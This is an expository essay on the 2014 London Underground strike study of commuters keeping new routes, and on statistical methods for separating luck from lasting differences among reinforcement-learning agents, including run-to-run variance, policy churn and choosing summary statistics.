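On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. All stations were open again on the 7th. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used the strike to test whether commuters who had to try another route would keep it once they no longer needed it. The figures below come from that working paper, which was later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* as Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017).

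London's Oyster travel cards record where and when each journey starts and ends. The researchers selected 18,113 people who had travelled every working morning for four weeks, excluding strike days, and on at least one day of the strike. They identified each person's usual journey from the days before the strike. To cancel out anything that affected all commuters equally, they compared how much the habits of commuters whom the strike disrupted changed afterwards with how much everyone else's did.

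The records don't show who had to change route, so the researchers tried several definitions. All the differences in this table are between the commuters who met the definition and those who didn't:

| Who counts as affected | Extra fall in use of the usual journey | Extra share who had switched | Extra fall in journey time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who left their usual journey during the strike | 5.7 points | 5.4 points | 1.2% |
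| People whose usual first or last station closed | 0.9 points | 2.6 points | 0.5% |
| People whose journeys took at least 20% more or less time during the strike | 2.1 points | 1.2 points | 0.5% |

The share who had switched is calculated only among people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. People count as having switched if they made a different journey on 14 February, the last working day in the data.

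Larcom and colleagues prefer the figure of 5.4 points. Many people change trains, and a closed interchange would have forced them onto another route even if their first and last stations stayed open. The definition based on closed stations puts these people in the comparison group, so it understates the effect. But the 5.4-point figure counts people as affected if they left their usual journey, which is partly a choice. Someone who happened to start a new job on 5 February would count as both affected by the strike and a lasting switcher. The definition based on closed stations largely avoids this problem because commuters had no say in which stations closed. The true share could well lie between 2.6 and 5.4 points.

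Some individual records look very much like exploration. One commuter had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, but started from Elverson Road during the strike. After the strike, the commuter alternated between the two stations for a while, then settled on Elverson Road.

The average time saving was small, at about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey by Larcom and colleagues' estimate. This average includes affected people who went back to their old route. By their preferred definition, more than half of the difference between the groups arose because the comparison group's journeys got 0.7 percent longer. The affected group's journeys got only about 10 seconds shorter. The new routes may have had other advantages that the cards don't record, such as emptier trains.

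People had probably missed better routes partly because the Underground map shows the order of stations but badly distorts distances. The strike tended to affect people more if their stations were in more distorted parts of the map, although not under every definition. People on slower lines also seemed more likely to switch.

People may have judged that looking for a better route wasn't worth the trouble. The researchers calculate that this would make sense only if trying the most promising alternative for one day cost a commuter more than £380. That is hard to believe, but the figure assumes that the savings last for four years, and the data cover only six working days after the strike. Some of the people who hadn't gone back to their old routes by 14 February may have done so in March. The working paper states that search costs are unlikely to explain the behaviour, and the journal version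 qualifies this to search costs *alone*.

The University of Cambridge announced that the strike had produced a net economic benefit, because the lasting gains to a few people were larger than the brief losses to many. That conclusion depends on the same four-year assumption and leaves out some losses, since the sample excludes anyone who stayed at home on both strike days.

Other economists have since looked for lasting effects of other disruptions. Beestermöller (2017) studied demand for inter-city buses after German rail strikes, and Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025) studied working from home after the COVID-19 lockdowns. These studies cover different populations and choices, so their results can't confirm or correct the London estimates.

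### Putting the world back

The station closures weren't random. They depended on which staff walked out, and people who use the closed stations may differ from people who use the others. Comparing each commuter with their own earlier behaviour removes fixed differences, such as how settled a person's routine is, but not changes that would have happened in those weeks anyway. Modirshanechi and colleagues avoided this problem because they could randomly assign the value of each person's goal. But their participants were clicking on disks for a few francs in a maze they would never see again, whereas the commuters had travelled their routes for weeks, if not years, and trying a bad route could make them late for work.

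Unlike the changes in the laboratory studies, the strike ended. After Xu and colleagues swapped the pictures, the old route no longer worked, so participants had to find another. Their success shows that they could adapt, but not that they had overlooked a better route before the swap. The London commuters could go back to their old commutes, so those who didn't had presumably found something they liked better.

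A laboratory experiment could combine these advantages. Researchers could let people settle into a route through a maze that also contains a shorter one. They could then block the familiar route for a randomly chosen half of the people, and reopen it after one round. The other half would show how many people find the shorter route without a blockage.

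## What the differences between agents show

When a few agents do very well under a perturbation and most do worse, the few may only have been lucky, so their success alone doesn't show that the perturbation brought out a rare ability. This caution applies to the 2024 grid simulation, where Constant and colleagues describe the few perturbed agents that collected the most rewards as "exceptional".

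### How many exceptional agents luck would produce

Suppose all the agents with altered beliefs were equally good and only luck decided how many rewards each one collected. Suppose also that the counts followed a Poisson distribution, which is the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. With the group's mean of 2.88, an agent's chance of collecting exactly $k$ rewards would be $e^{-2.88} \times 2.88^k / k!$.

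| Rewards collected | Share of agents | Compared with the usual baseline count of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 45% | worse |
| 3 | 22% | the same |
| 4 to 7 | 32% | better |
| 8 or more | 1% | much better |

About a third of these agents would beat the baseline, although none is better than the others. This fits the published result that the best quarter all beat it.

In the study's chart, a box covers the middle half of each group, and an agent counts as an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 box heights beyond the box. In this illustration the box runs from 2 to 4, so an agent needs at least eight rewards to count as an outlier. A single agent has slightly less than a 1 percent chance of getting that many, but the chance that at least one of 100 agents does is about 62 percent. A group of equally good agents would therefore usually include at least one that looks exceptional.

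The baseline group had almost no chance of producing a high count, because 99 of its agents took the same route across the same map and so amount to a single draw. Counts in the perturbed groups may also have varied more than in a Poisson distribution, since some agents walked further and passed more rewards. High counts would then be even more common.

In the condition with moving rewards, all 100 agents, including Agent 47, had the same beliefs. None could learn, so they were really 100 runs of one agent.

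### Four sources of spread

In most experiments the agents can differ in lasting ways as well. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to an individual rat and the algorithm that produces it to a breed. Just as two rats of the same breed differ by nature and nurture, two agents from the same algorithm can differ because their networks started with different random weights or because they learned from different data.

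| Source of the difference | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Luck within a run | The rewards happened to lie on the agent's path | Run the same agent again |
| Chance in training | The network started with unhelpful weights | Train the same design several times and test each agent repeatedly |
| Design | One agent has a memory and another doesn't | Compare groups of agents trained the same way |
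| History | One agent has met a change of rules before | Give agents of the same design different pasts |

Real comparisons often mix these sources. For instance, Qwen and Llama responded differently to random rewards, but they differ in both design and training data.

The effects of chance can grow during a run, because a small early difference can change every later step. In 2026, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* tested five language models on a benchmark for using software tools, with ten random seeds each. Scores were stable on tasks with a single turn but varied by up to about 3 percent on tasks with several turns.

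### Running each agent again

To separate luck from lasting differences, a researcher can run each agent $n$ times with new random draws and average its scores. The variance of these averages between agents is then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{agent}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs of the same agent. More runs shrink only the second term.

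In the Poisson illustration, suppose an agent collects eight rewards in one run, and a researcher then runs it 20 more times. Its average over the new runs will typically be within 0.4 of 2.88 if it was only lucky, and within about 0.5 of 6 if it really averages 6 rewards. Twenty runs are plenty to tell these cases apart, but one run isn't enough. For an agent with altered beliefs, the researcher would have to keep the same sequence of belief changes and scatter the rewards afresh, because a different sequence would make it a different agent.

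In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) ran this kind of test on 60 agents in a small grid world. Each agent saw only the squares in front of it and had 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Only half the agents had a memory. After training, Reveron-Fonseca evaluated every agent three more times with its weights fixed.

Luck in the evaluation accounted for 16 percent of the variance in final success between agents with a memory and 37 percent between agents without one, so most of the spread in both groups reflected real differences between agents. Luck accounted for 76 percent of the variance in whether an agent was judged to have "acquired" the task, which required at least 75 percent success on two consecutive checks during training. Repeating the checks changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 agents with a memory. Verdicts like "acquired" and "exceptional" depend on a threshold, so a small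 change in score can reverse them.

In other experiments, chance explained even more of the differences between agents. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examines labels that rate how difficult training problems are for a language model. Separately trained models disagreed about these labels, but evaluating the same model twice, with newly sampled answers, produced about 81 percent as much disagreement. With four times as many samples, the figure was still about 74 percent.

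Both patterns can occur in one experiment on a physical robot. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket and tested them on ten fixed arrangements of the balls. When Cowling tested the same trained policy twice, its score changed by 2 out of 10 on average. Agents trained on the same demonstrations with ACT, a policy trained from scratch, mostly differed no more than chance would explain, but ten runs per agent could only have revealed large differences.

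SmolVLA, a pretrained model, did show lasting differences. Four agents trained on the same 200 demonstrations succeeded 1, 3, 4 and 7 times out of ten. They failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 runs, a difference very unlikely to be due to luck, but had similar success rates once they started. So the agents differed in how readily they began, with little sign that some handled the ball better. The demonstrations began with a few seconds before the human operator moved, and Cowling suggests that chance in training affected how strongly each agent learned to copy that pause.

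A lasting difference can also mislead a researcher who trains only one agent. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes three training runs with the same reward. One measure of behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs, and each value was statistically significant within its own run. Testing any one of these agents again would probably have confirmed its result, so a researcher could discover that the reward had no consistent effect only by training more agents.

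### When the design differs

An agent's design can change how it explores without clearly changing how well it performs. In *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025) trained 30 networks at each of six sizes on a four-option bandit problem with drifting payoffs. Larger networks used more directed exploration and less random exploration. On average, the smallest networks fell 1,394 points short of the best possible reward and the largest fell 1,209 short, but the statistical evidence for a difference was inconclusive.

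The researchers retrained two of the largest networks, which had each fallen short by more than 8,000 points. If the other 28 averaged about 1,209, keeping the two failures would have raised the group's average shortfall to at least 1,660, worse than that of the smallest networks, but would hardly have changed the median. Patterson and colleagues note that scientists who study rats sometimes exclude very poor performers because they know of genes that cause the problem. Researchers who train networks usually have no such justification, so if large networks occasionally fail completely, those failures should count as part of the design's performance.

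Even a large and repeatable difference between designs can have an unexpected cause. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, agents with a memory succeeded 84 percent of the time and agents without one 59 percent. The agents apparently used their memory mostly to count their steps rather than to remember where things were. In a second experiment, a network of the same size without a memory came within 3.3 percentage points of the agents with a memory once it received the number of steps taken so far.

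### When the history differs

*Can an AI agent hit a moving target?* (Shi, 2022) compares agents of the same design in a simulated economy. Each agent plays a household that decides how much to save and how much money to hold, and its reward depends on its consumption. The government raises its inflation target from 2 to 10 percent without telling the agents. High inflation makes holding a lot of money costly, but at first the agents behave as before, and their consumption drops by about 40 percent.

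In the first experiment, three agents had the same experience but explored to different degrees. Shi added random noise to their decisions, with a standard deviation of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The agent that explored most adjusted its consumption first, roughly 600 periods after the change, and had the highest average reward around the transition. The agent that explored least adjusted last. Over the whole simulation, however, the agent with the middle setting did best, because random decisions lower the reward when nothing is changing.

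In the second experiment, three agents had the same level of exploration but different past experience. One had never experienced a change in the inflation target, one had experienced a similar change once, and one twice. The inexperienced agent took about 1,000 periods to start catching up with the other two, which adjusted faster and more smoothly.

Both results are plausible, but Shi shows only one agent for each setting. If exploration had no effect, three agents would still fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The inexperienced agent in the second experiment took several hundred periods longer to adjust than the quickest agent in the first, although neither had experienced a change before. Either chance or their levels of exploration might explain the gap.

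It is also unclear what the experienced agents had learned. They store past events and learn from random samples of them, so they may only have remembered what to do when inflation is high. To find out whether they had become better at adapting in general, one would have to test them on a different kind of change.

### Agents that keep changing their minds

An agent's choices can change a great deal during training even if nobody perturbs anything. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that in a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single learning update changed the agent's highest-rated action in about 10 percent of states. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

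Over a training run of ten million updates, this adds up to about a million changes of preference per state. Most of them don't improve the agent. Even after performance had levelled off, about 5 percent of preferences still changed at each update. Many of these changes probably don't affect the score, as when going up and then left leads to the same square as going left and then up.

Schaul and colleagues think that churn needs both noisy updates and a deep network, in which adjusting the value of one action can shift the values of actions everywhere else. When they froze all but the top layer of a trained network, churn dropped sharply. Keeping the training data fixed hardly reduced it.

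Churn also makes agents explore. DQN agents normally make some random moves, but in many games they still learned well when these stopped after the first 2 percent of training. When the researchers also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour, by having them act on an older copy of the network, performance collapsed in most games.

A study that claims a perturbation made a learning agent's choices more varied therefore needs to compare that agent with an unperturbed one trained for the same number of updates. If each update changed the preferred action in a random 10 percent of states, 65 percent of states would have had at least one change after ten updates. This comparison matters most for agents that learn the value of each action, like DQN. Schaul and colleagues had only preliminary evidence of high churn in agents that learn a policy directly. The comparison doesn't apply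 to the agents in the 2024 grid simulation, because they didn't learn.

### Modelling individuals

Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* that when agents are meant to explain animals, it is a mistake to average out the differences between agents, as researchers usually do. Animals of the same species differ in consistent ways, and natural selection depends on such differences. A model that produces one best policy, or one average animal, leaves them out.

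Govoni and colleagues want differences between agents to emerge from processes that could occur in nature. They consider it biologically implausible to reward agents for being different, though engineers can get variety that way. Agents might instead give different weights to conflicting goals such as speed and accuracy, or influence one another in a group. Early experiences can also have lasting effects, as in the "hot stove effect", where a single bad experience makes an agent avoid an option permanently.

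Suppose 100 identical robots each try a new door that has a prize behind it 60 percent of the time, and any robot that finds nothing never goes back. About 40 robots will avoid the door every time a researcher tests them. If the researcher wipes all their memories and starts again, a different group of about 40 will avoid it. The researcher can learn from retesting the robots that the difference between them lasts, and from retraining them that it began as luck.

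The proposal by Govoni and colleagues contains no new experiment. They write that it is unclear whether randomness alone can produce differences as wide as those in animals. Some of them had earlier found a range of equally successful strategies using algorithms that evolve a whole population, but nobody has tested whether this variety remains when each agent learns for itself. Govoni and colleagues also list nine mechanisms that could produce individual differences, so finding variety in a simulation does little to show which mechanism creates it in animals.

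There are also good reasons to average over agents. Patterson and colleagues point out that researchers average over rats to describe the breed, and that most people who test an algorithm also want to know how it performs in general. An engineer choosing between two algorithms has little use for a theory of why one trained agent turned out timid. Modelling individuals makes sense only when the differences themselves need explaining and repeated tests have shown that they last, and Cowling's ACT agents may have no lasting differences to model.

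### What an average can hide

If 100 agents each collect three rewards, two perturbations could affect them differently. One could lower 90 agents to two rewards and raise ten to 13. The other could raise 75 agents to four and lower 25 to zero.

| | Mean | Median | Agents that did worse | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 | 3 | – | 3 |
| First perturbation | 3.1 | 2 | 90% | 2 |
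| Second perturbation | 3.0 | 4 | 25% | 0 |

The first perturbation harmed nine agents in ten, even though the mean improved slightly. The second helped most agents but left a quarter with nothing, and the mean did not change. The median would show the harm in the first case but not in the second.

A mean can describe a result that hardly any agent gets. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents per game with each of three algorithms and had each agent play its game 100 times. With one algorithm, scores in the game Q\*bert formed two separate clusters, and the mean of 2,425 fell between them, among the least common scores. In another set of results, all ten agents had nearly the same wide range of scores, so a few plays from each could have made some agents look better than others.

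Clary and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores, both for each agent and across agents. If there is room for only a few numbers, the right ones depend on the question:

| Question | Summary to report |
|---|---|
| How much will a large group collect in total? | The mean |
| How does a typical agent do? | The median |
| How badly can it go? | The average of the worst tenth |
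| Did the perturbation help most agents? | The share that improved, comparing each agent with itself |
| Is an unusual agent really unusual? | Its average over new runs |

To measure the share of agents that improved, researchers need to run the same agents with and without the perturbation. Suppose half the agents in an unperturbed group score 2 and half score 4, and a separate perturbed group has the same scores. The perturbation may have changed nothing, or it may have turned every 2 into a 4 and every 4 into a 2. In a simulation, researchers can tell these cases apart by running each agent both ways, several times if luck has a large effect on the scores.

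A perturbation that harms most agents can still be worthwhile if someone can identify and keep the few that benefit, as Tang and colleagues did with the policies from their altered games. Choosing the agent with the highest single score is risky because it favours agents whose scores vary a lot. It is safer to choose an agent on one set of runs and measure its performance on another. If the 100 grid agents differed only by luck, the winner would average 2.88 rewards on the next run, like all the others.
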